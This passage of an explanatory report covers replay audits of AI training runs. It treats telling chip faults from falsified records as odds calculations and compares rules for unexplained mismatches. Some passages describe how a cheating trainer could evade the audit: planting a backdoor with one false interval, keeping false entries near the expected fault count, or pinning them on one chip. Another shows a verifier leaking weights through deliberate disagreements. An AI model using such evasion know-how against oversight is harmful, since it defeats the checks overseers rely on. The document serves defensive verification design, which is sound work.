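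This is the worst case, since most silent faults barely affect the loss. But a verifier who wants to interpret the count should draw at least part of the sample at random from the whole run and evaluate that part separately.

### A trainer who falsified a single interval

A dishonest trainer may need to falsify only one interval. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The audit has only a 1% chance of picking that interval. Xia and colleagues calculate that a verifier would have to check 180 of 200 steps to have a 90% chance of including a single false one.

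Counting mismatches cannot expose a trainer who falsifies a single interval. The expected number of mismatches is 0.12, compared with 0.11 for an honest trainer, so finding one favours dishonesty by a likelihood ratio of only 1.08 to 1. The verifier has to investigate the mismatch itself. If one trainer in ten falsifies one interval, 1,000 runs contain 100 false intervals and 11,000 intervals with faults. Before further inquiry, the odds that a given mismatch is a false entry are therefore 1 to 110.

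For the probability of a false entry to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the evidence from examining the error and the chip would have to favour a false entry by about 2,100 to 1. The following table shows how far each finding on its own would shift the odds from a starting point of 1 to 110.

| Finding | Chance if a chip failed | Chance if the trainer falsified the interval | Odds of a false entry afterwards |
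|---|---|---|---|
| The chip passes the vendor's diagnostics | 75% | nearly 100% | 1 to 83 |
| The recorded output is zero | 51% | at most 100% | at most 1 to 56 |
| The chip passes a long replay test | 24% | nearly 100% | 1 to 26 |
| The errors begin on chips throughout the cluster | 0.1% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 4.5 to 1 |
| The chip repeats the recorded error exactly | 50% (assumed) | 0.1% (assumed) | 1 to 55,000 |

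The 75% comes from Lei and colleagues, who found that vendor diagnostics missed six of eight bad machines. With only eight machines, the true share could be between 35% and 97%, but even at 35%, passing the diagnostics would favour a false entry over a faulty chip by less than 3 to 1. The 51% is the share of wrong values that were zeros in circuits simulated by Tung and colleagues, so a zero is only weak evidence that work was skipped.

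The 24% figure is a rough estimate. It assumes that the test is long enough to catch a persistent fault 95% of the time and that a fifth of all faults are transient, the highest share consistent with ByteDance's data. The test would then miss every transient fault and 5% of the rest: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. Defects that show up too rarely for the test to catch would raise this figure and weaken the evidence further.

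The verifier should not multiply the ratios for the two chip tests. A defect that appears once in a hundred million operations would probably escape both tests for the same reason, so passing the second test adds less evidence than its ratio in the table implies.

None of the studies of faulty chips or replay audits described so far gives figures for the last two rows. The assumed values only show how strong such findings could be, and the results depend heavily on them. The 0.1% in the last row assumes that a cheating trainer would hardly ever know of a bad chip and copy its error into the record. If one cheating trainer in ten did so, an exact repetition would favour a fault by 5 to 1 instead of 500 to 1.

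Even the odds of 4.5 to 1 cover only two explanations. A verifier who has ruled out a chip fault must still consider honest mistakes in the software or settings, which those odds don't include.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's proposal for checking agreements between rival states, calls for tests to find the typical false alarms and their causes. Such tests could supply many of the missing numbers. Testing GPUs known to be faulty, like those ByteDance has collected, would show how often a real fault produces each finding.

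The figures for false entries are harder to obtain, because collecting them requires someone to try to deceive the verifier. Cankaya warns that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a copy of the verification system. A real cheat might therefore look more like a fault than any cheat the testers had thought of.

### Several errors from one chip

The Poisson calculation treats faults as independent, but a bad chip usually produces repeated errors. The 18 incidents on 13 GPUs at ByteDance probably understate how often faults recur on the same chip, since engineers removed bad GPUs once they found them.

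Selecting intervals at random partly solves the problem of repeated faults from one chip. If a chip spoils five neighbouring intervals, an audit of 1% of the run is unlikely to pick more than one of them. But repeated faults also make the total vary widely between runs. Most honest runs may contain about 11 faults, while a run with an unnoticed bad chip contains many more.

Suppose one run in ten has a chip that starts to fail on day 30 and then spoils one interval a day, 60 in all. With the other 11 faults, 71 intervals are wrong, and the audit finds 0.71 mismatches on average. An honest trainer with this bad luck has a 3.5% chance of three or more mismatches, compared with 0.02% in the simple model. Since the verifier doesn't know whether the run had such a chip, it has to average over both cases:

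| Number found | Mismatches, simple model | Mismatches, if one run in ten has such a chip | Distinct sources, if one run in ten has such a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| 2 | 40 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| 3 | 1,100 to 1 | 71 to 1 | 510 to 1 |

The possibility of one bad chip weakens the evidence from three mismatches by a factor of about 16. Allowing for that chip also raises the average number of faults per run from 11 to 17, but this increase explains only part of the weakening. If every run had the same average of 17 and the faults were independent, three mismatches would still favour dishonesty by about 320 to 1.

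The last column counts distinct sources, so mismatches that the verifier traces to the same chip count once, and each false interval counts as a separate source. Three mismatches from three different chips are much harder to attribute to chance than three from one chip, so counting sources recovers most of the lost evidence.

A trainer who knows this rule could always falsify the work of the same chip, so that all the false intervals count as one source. The verifier should therefore test any chip with several mismatches especially thoroughly. If the chip really spoiled 60 intervals in 60 days, it should fail again under similar work, unless its defect depends on conditions that the test does not reproduce.

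### Faults missing from the estimate

If the true number of faults is 33, three times the estimate, an honest trainer has a 28% chance of at least one mismatch, and three mismatches favour dishonesty by only 51 to 1. The ratio is 560 to 1 with the 14 faults implied by the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues counted, and 6,600 to 1 with the six implied by Meta's Llama 3 run. The strength of the evidence from three mismatches therefore varies more than a hundredfold across plausible fault rates.

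If the estimated fault rate is too low, an honest trainer's ordinary faults will look suspicious. A trainer can give the verifier a better estimate than any average from another company by showing how many faults its own monitoring caught and how much of the work that monitoring covered.

Software bugs, such as the race conditions that Zhou and colleagues found, also add to the number of mismatches an honest trainer produces. No published rate covers such bugs in otherwise deterministic runs. Counting distinct chips does not guard against this, because the same bug can cause mismatches on any chip. The verifier should not count mismatches it has traced to a bug.

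### Errors in the verifier's own replays

The verifier's chips fail too. Replaying 1% of the run takes 1% of the original computing time, about 216,000 GPU-hours, so at the same fault rate the verifier should expect 0.11 faults of its own, the same number it expects in an honest trainer's 100 intervals. Counting both doubles the expected number of faults to 0.22 and raises the chance of at least one mismatch from 10% to 20%.

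The verifier's expected number of faults grows with the amount of work it does, which may exceed the share it set out to check. When Xia and colleagues checked every step of a 100-step run, their verifier replayed 395 steps, because it treated each step separately and often had to repeat earlier ones. In the example, repeating steps at the same rate would raise the verifier's expected faults to about 0.43.

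A faulty chip in the verifier's cluster could cause more false mismatches than these averages suggest. If the verifier uses 1,000 GPUs, the audit takes nine days, and the same GPU may take part in every replay. If it corrupts a third of the replays, the verifier would see about 33 mismatches, and an honest trainer would appear to have falsified a third of the run.

The verifier can remove nearly all these errors by replaying only the failed intervals a second time on different machines, which takes about 2,160 GPU-hours per interval. A fault has a 0.11% chance of spoiling any one replay, so both replays of an interval would go wrong about once in 830,000 cases. Even then, they would mislead the verifier only if they produced the same wrong bits.

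Zheng and colleagues likewise consider it unlikely that all copies of a replay go wrong identically, because bad GPUs are rare and fail independently. A design flaw shared by all the chips would break the assumption of independence.

### How many mismatches are enough

After the second replay, the verifier can ask how many mismatches would make it 95% sure that the trainer falsified 300 intervals. If it audited s of the 10,000 intervals, expects F faults in the run and found k mismatches, the likelihood ratio is

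e^(−300 × s ÷ 10,000) × (1 + 300 ÷ F)ᵏ

The first factor counts in the trainer's favour and becomes stronger as the audit grows. The second counts against the trainer and grows with every mismatch. Multiplying the ratio by the prior odds gives these thresholds:

| Intervals audited | Faults in the run | Threshold if 1 trainer in 100 cheats | If 1 in 10 cheats | If 1 in 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
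| 100 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 33 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 300 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

These thresholds come from the simple model, so they apply to mismatches from different chips and are somewhat too low if a run may contain a very bad chip. The prior odds matter about as much as the fault rate in a small audit, but they hardly matter in an audit of 1,000 intervals, where an honest trainer would have about one mismatch and the dishonest one about 31.

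A larger audit has a higher threshold but catches more cheating trainers. If one trainer in 100 cheats, the threshold for an audit of 100 intervals is four mismatches, which a trainer with 300 false intervals would reach only 38% of the time. For an audit of 300 intervals, the threshold is five, which the same trainer would reach 96% of the time and an honest trainer would reach about once in 40,000 audits.

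The verifier can therefore respond to an ambiguous first result by replaying more intervals. After one mismatch in 100 intervals, for example, it can draw another 200. If they all match, the combined result of one mismatch in 300 favours an honest trainer over one who falsified 300 intervals by about 290 to 1. The extra replays would take around 430,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of the original run. The verifier should fix the number of extra intervals before it starts, so that it can't stop when the results suit it.

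A careful trainer would not falsify 300 intervals. Shavit assumes an opponent who breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, and such a trainer could keep the number of false intervals close to the number of faults the verifier expects. With 11 false intervals, finding three mismatches in 100 replayed intervals favours dishonesty by only 7 to 1. Even if the verifier replayed the entire run and found 22 mismatches, when it expected 11 from faults, the count would favour dishonesty by 70 to 1, and the verifier would still have to examine each mismatch to find out which intervals were false.

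## Agreeing beforehand what happens to unexplained mismatches

Even a careful inquiry will leave some mismatches unexplained, and the verifier still has to respond to them. The two sides will find it easier to agree on a response before the run, when neither knows which side it will favour.

Cankaya describes a dilemma for an agreement between rival states, because the verifier cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether it came from cheating, a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. A state risks less by cheating if it knows that the other side will accept a malfunction as an excuse. But if the verifier treats every technical error as a deliberate violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

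### How excuses and false alarms weaken deterrence

Cankaya borrows a model from cryptography called the covert adversary, an opponent who will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. A state that wants to break an agreement while appearing to honour it fits this description. The verifier doesn't have to stop every attempt, because a single discovery exposes the cheat. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

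The earlier audit of 100 intervals out of 10,000 has a 95% chance of picking at least one of 300 false intervals, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain would deter a trainer from falsifying that many. If the trainer falsifies only one interval, the chance is 1%, and the penalty has to exceed 100 times the gain.

Suppose the verifier accepts a chip fault as the explanation for nine out of ten false intervals it finds. A trainer with 300 false intervals has only a 26% chance of facing a penalty, so the penalty must be nearly four times the gain from cheating to deter it. For a trainer with a single false interval, the penalty must be 1,000 times the gain.

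The simple formula leaves out penalties for honest trainers. A trainer who risks a penalty even when honest has less to lose by cheating, so the condition becomes

(chance of a penalty if cheating − chance of a penalty if honest) × penalty > gain

If every mismatch brings a penalty, an honest trainer with 11 faulty intervals has a 10.4% chance of being penalized. Falsifying one more interval raises the chance to 11.3%, so the penalty has to be about 112 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Few trainers would sign such an agreement, because the honest ones would lose on average almost 12 times what a cheat stood to gain.

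Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018) studied a related problem in cyberwarfare, where a defender cannot be sure who attacked and is worse off if it retaliates against the innocent. In their model, improving only detection or only identification can lead to more attacks, but improving both reduces them. A defender who can commit to a policy in advance may also retaliate less after some signals. These results apply only loosely to replay, because the defender chooses among several possible attackers, while a verifier chooses between one trainer and a faulty chip. Still, they are a reason to doubt that replaying more intervals can make up for poor evidence about what caused a mismatch.

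### Holding the trainer responsible for every mismatch

Under strict responsibility, the trainer has to find and repeat any corrupted steps before it submits the final record. Every mismatch that remains counts against it, whatever the cause, so it gains nothing by blaming a chip. The verifier doesn't have to investigate the cause, and the trainer discloses only what a replay requires. The rule also gives trainers a strong reason to monitor their hardware. Such monitoring slowed ByteDance's training by less than 1%.

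An honest trainer is unlikely to fail the audit under this rule if its monitoring catches almost every fault. If the monitoring misses one faulty interval, the audit has a 1% chance of picking it. But if the monitoring misses a chip that spoils one interval a day for 60 days, the trainer has a 45% chance of failing.

Repairs can also take a lot of computation. If the trainer learns on day 90 that a chip made an error on day 30, it has to repeat 60 days of training, because every later step built on the corrupted weights. On 10,000 GPUs that takes 14.4 million GPU-hours. A milder version of the rule would let the trainer declare the faulty interval before the audit and leave it in the record, since the later intervals still replay correctly. The verifier would then have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

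Strict responsibility is reasonable when the penalty is modest, such as paying for a larger audit, but it is a poor basis for accusing a state of breaking a treaty.

### Allowing a fixed number of mismatches

The parties could instead agree that a certain number of unexplained mismatches will have no consequences. The table shows how often three trainers would fail the audit of 100 intervals under different allowances. The bad chip is the one from the earlier example, which spoils 60 intervals in addition to the usual 11.

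| Mismatches allowed | Honest trainer, 11 faulty intervals | Honest trainer with a bad chip, 71 faulty intervals | Trainer with 300 false intervals and 11 faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 51% | 96% |
| One | 0.6% | 16% | 82% |
| Two | 0.02% | 3.5% | 60% |

Allowing one unexplained mismatch removes most false alarms and still catches most cheating on this scale, but a dishonest trainer could falsify some intervals and still pass. The audit covers 1% of the run, so one mismatch in the sample corresponds to about 100 in the whole run. A trainer with 89 false intervals and 11 faulty ones would pass about 74% of the time without having to explain any mismatch.

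How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If it limits the size of training runs, 89 intervals are less than 1% of the computation, too little to train a second large model. If it forbids hidden behaviours, any allowance is hard to justify, because planting one may take only a single false interval.

The parties also have to agree on how many unexplained mismatches to allow. The published fault rates leave room for argument, and a trainer has an interest in claiming that its chips are unreliable. Basing the allowance on the trainer's past mismatches would reward bad hardware, so it would be better to base it on a joint test of the cluster before the run.

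### Investigating each mismatch in stages

Cankaya calls for an agreed procedure in which disclosure grows step by step until the parties can attribute a mismatch to technical error or malice. He does not specify the steps, partly because he considers the matter political.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings of any kind. The verifier can start by asking for clarification. They note that arms control studies recommend a permanent commission for this. The verifier can then investigate the suspicious area further, for example by checking a larger sample, and later demand more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it can demand that the trainer switch off its clusters during the investigation. The parties enforcing the agreement can also impose a partial penalty, or impose a penalty with some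 probability.

Baker and colleagues did not design this list for faulty chips. Adapted to a mismatch that a second replay has confirmed, it might look like this:

| Stage | What the trainer provides | What would settle the case |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any entry for that step in the sealed fault log | The logged error accounts for the whole mismatch |
| Focused investigation | Access to the disputed operation and the chip that ran it | The chip repeats the recorded error |
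| More intrusive checks | Parts of the code or data, and interviews with staff | Inspectors find a software bug or an undeclared change |
| Closure without a cause | Nothing more | The rule that the parties agreed for open cases |

An honest trainer with a bad chip has a good chance of clearing itself at the second stage, because testing the chip can reveal the fault. A trainer that invents a fault has to produce a log entry and a chip that fails under test, so the excuse is harder to use than under an allowance, which requires no explanation. Baker and colleagues add that the burden of a focused investigation gives the trainer a reason to avoid one by being careful.

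An inquiry may never reach an answer, because no amount of disclosure can prove that a transient fault occurred. It may fall short of Cankaya's goal of a procedure that always ends in an attribution. The parties therefore need a rule for open cases, and must again choose between strict responsibility and an allowance, or compromise with a partial penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty to stop a party from building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. It would also penalize some honest trainers, so it should start small and grow with the number of open cases that have no common source.

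An inquiry into a chip also needs deadlines, because waiting weakens the evidence. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect verifiers to want checks soon after the computation, but the inspected party may prefer to wait until its data are less sensitive.

### Hardware errors in the governance proposals

Baker and colleagues list hardware errors among the obstacles to repeating a trained model's work exactly. They call such errors very rare, citing studies with upper figures of one and 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. They propose repeating calculations that show large discrepancies and, if necessary, monitoring the hardware and using error-correcting memory.

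These figures are a poor guide to training runs. At ByteDance's rate, a billion GPU-hours would contain about 500 silent faults, which is 17 to 500 times as many as these figures imply. Error-correcting memory does not detect mistakes in arithmetic, and repeating the calculation does not explain an error by the trainer's chip.

Baker and colleagues suggest either eliminating random variation between training runs or modelling it statistically. They note that in some experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of a violation. That is encouraging for ordinary rounding differences, but a chip fault can cause far larger errors than rounding does.

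Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose rerunning parts of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust. Their description of the method does not cover replays that fail because of a faulty chip, and they leave enforcement out of scope. They do say that effective verification should make violations many times more costly, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. By that standard, a few unexplained intervals are tolerable, because a trainer who can hide only 1% of its computation in them would need 100 times as long to train a forbidden model of the same size.

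Harack and colleagues treat the required level of certainty as a political choice. They point out that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable, and that states can add or intensify checks if they want more confidence. They expect reproducing a model from its training plan to leave small discrepancies that "might be ascribed to hardware noise". That expectation fits training that is not fully deterministic, but in a deterministic run even a tiny discrepancy needs an explanation.

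None of these discussions sets an acceptable number of mismatches or a rule for a wrong result whose cause remains unknown.

### Commercial disputes

Commercial systems can resolve a mismatch without establishing its cause. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a system for checking the output of language models. Anyone who recomputes an answer and gets a different one can post a deposit and open a dispute. The two sides narrow the difference down to one operation, then a program on a blockchain, or another trusted referee, recomputes that operation to determine which side is right. The training scheme by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh likewise penalises whichever side is wrong, whatever the reason.

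This is strict responsibility for both sides, which can work because a company can treat faults as a cost of doing business. If a provider lost $10,000 for every silent fault, then at ByteDance's fault rate it would lose about half a cent per GPU-hour, which it could add to its prices. The customer wants a correct result and has little reason to care why an earlier one was wrong.

A regulator that imposes fines could use the same approach. It suits a treaty less well, because the main penalty may be sanctions or the end of the agreement, and a state cannot budget for those as it would for a small fee.

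### What an inquiry may reveal

A replay requires the model's weights, code and training data. Scher and Thiergart warn that these could become some of a government's most sensitive secrets. Cankaya would therefore keep the evaluation in an isolated facility inside the trainer's data centre. At least three small clusters would run the same check, one trusted by the trainer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A result would leave the facility only if the clusters' results match, and it would normally contain little more than the hashes of the items checked.

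Silent faults cause a problem here too, because an error in one cluster makes the results disagree and no output is released. The verifier could also cause a disagreement on purpose to steal information. Its cluster might return a wrong result only if a particular bit of the trainer's weights is 1, so that whether the check passes reveals that bit. The trainer then has the same attribution problem as the verifier, since it cannot tell whether a disagreement came from a faulty chip or an attempt to steal information.

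Cankaya proposes a budget for such faults and an investigation if the verifier exceeds it. He leaves open how much leakage is acceptable. In the example audit, the verifier's cluster would have 0.11 faults on average, so a budget of one fault would lead to a needless investigation in about one audit in 180.

Investigating a mismatch usually requires more information than a pass or fail. Baker and colleagues caution that a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal an algorithm or some of the training data, and a single disputed row of a matrix can be that large. The clusters could recompute the row inside the facility and release only the position and size of the error and the chip's serial number.

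If automated checks cannot settle the case, people may have to inspect the material. Harack and colleagues note that a verifier would trust human assessors more than software, but that the assessors might remember secrets or pass them on. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the trainer's own staff, who already know the material, and letting the verifier inspect code only later.

Testing a chip can also expose secrets. A rival learns from the results how reliable the trainer's hardware is, and could learn how the manufacturer made the chip by taking it apart. Harack and colleagues expect chip companies to guard such knowledge fiercely, though they are discussing the verification of new chip designs, not defects. A replay test only requires running a calculation on the chip, so the parties could agree in advance that nobody will open it.

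### The lack of a realistic trial

No published trial appears to have tested whether a verifier can tell real chip faults from false training records. The closest experiment, in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), tested honest and dishonest records of AI workflows whose outputs vary from run to run. The check accepted all 15 honest records and rejected every record that contained an answer copied from an unrelated question. With only 15 honest records, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%. The variation also came from the models' outputs, not from faulty hardware.

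The experiment included attackers who knew how the check worked and chose their false answers to pass it. A trial with faulty chips would need such attackers too. It could mix honest runs on GPUs with known defects and runs falsified by a separate team, without telling the verifier which were which. It could then apply all three rules to the same runs and count how many honest trainers each rule penalised and how many false records it let through. Baker and colleagues already call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing of verification methods in general.
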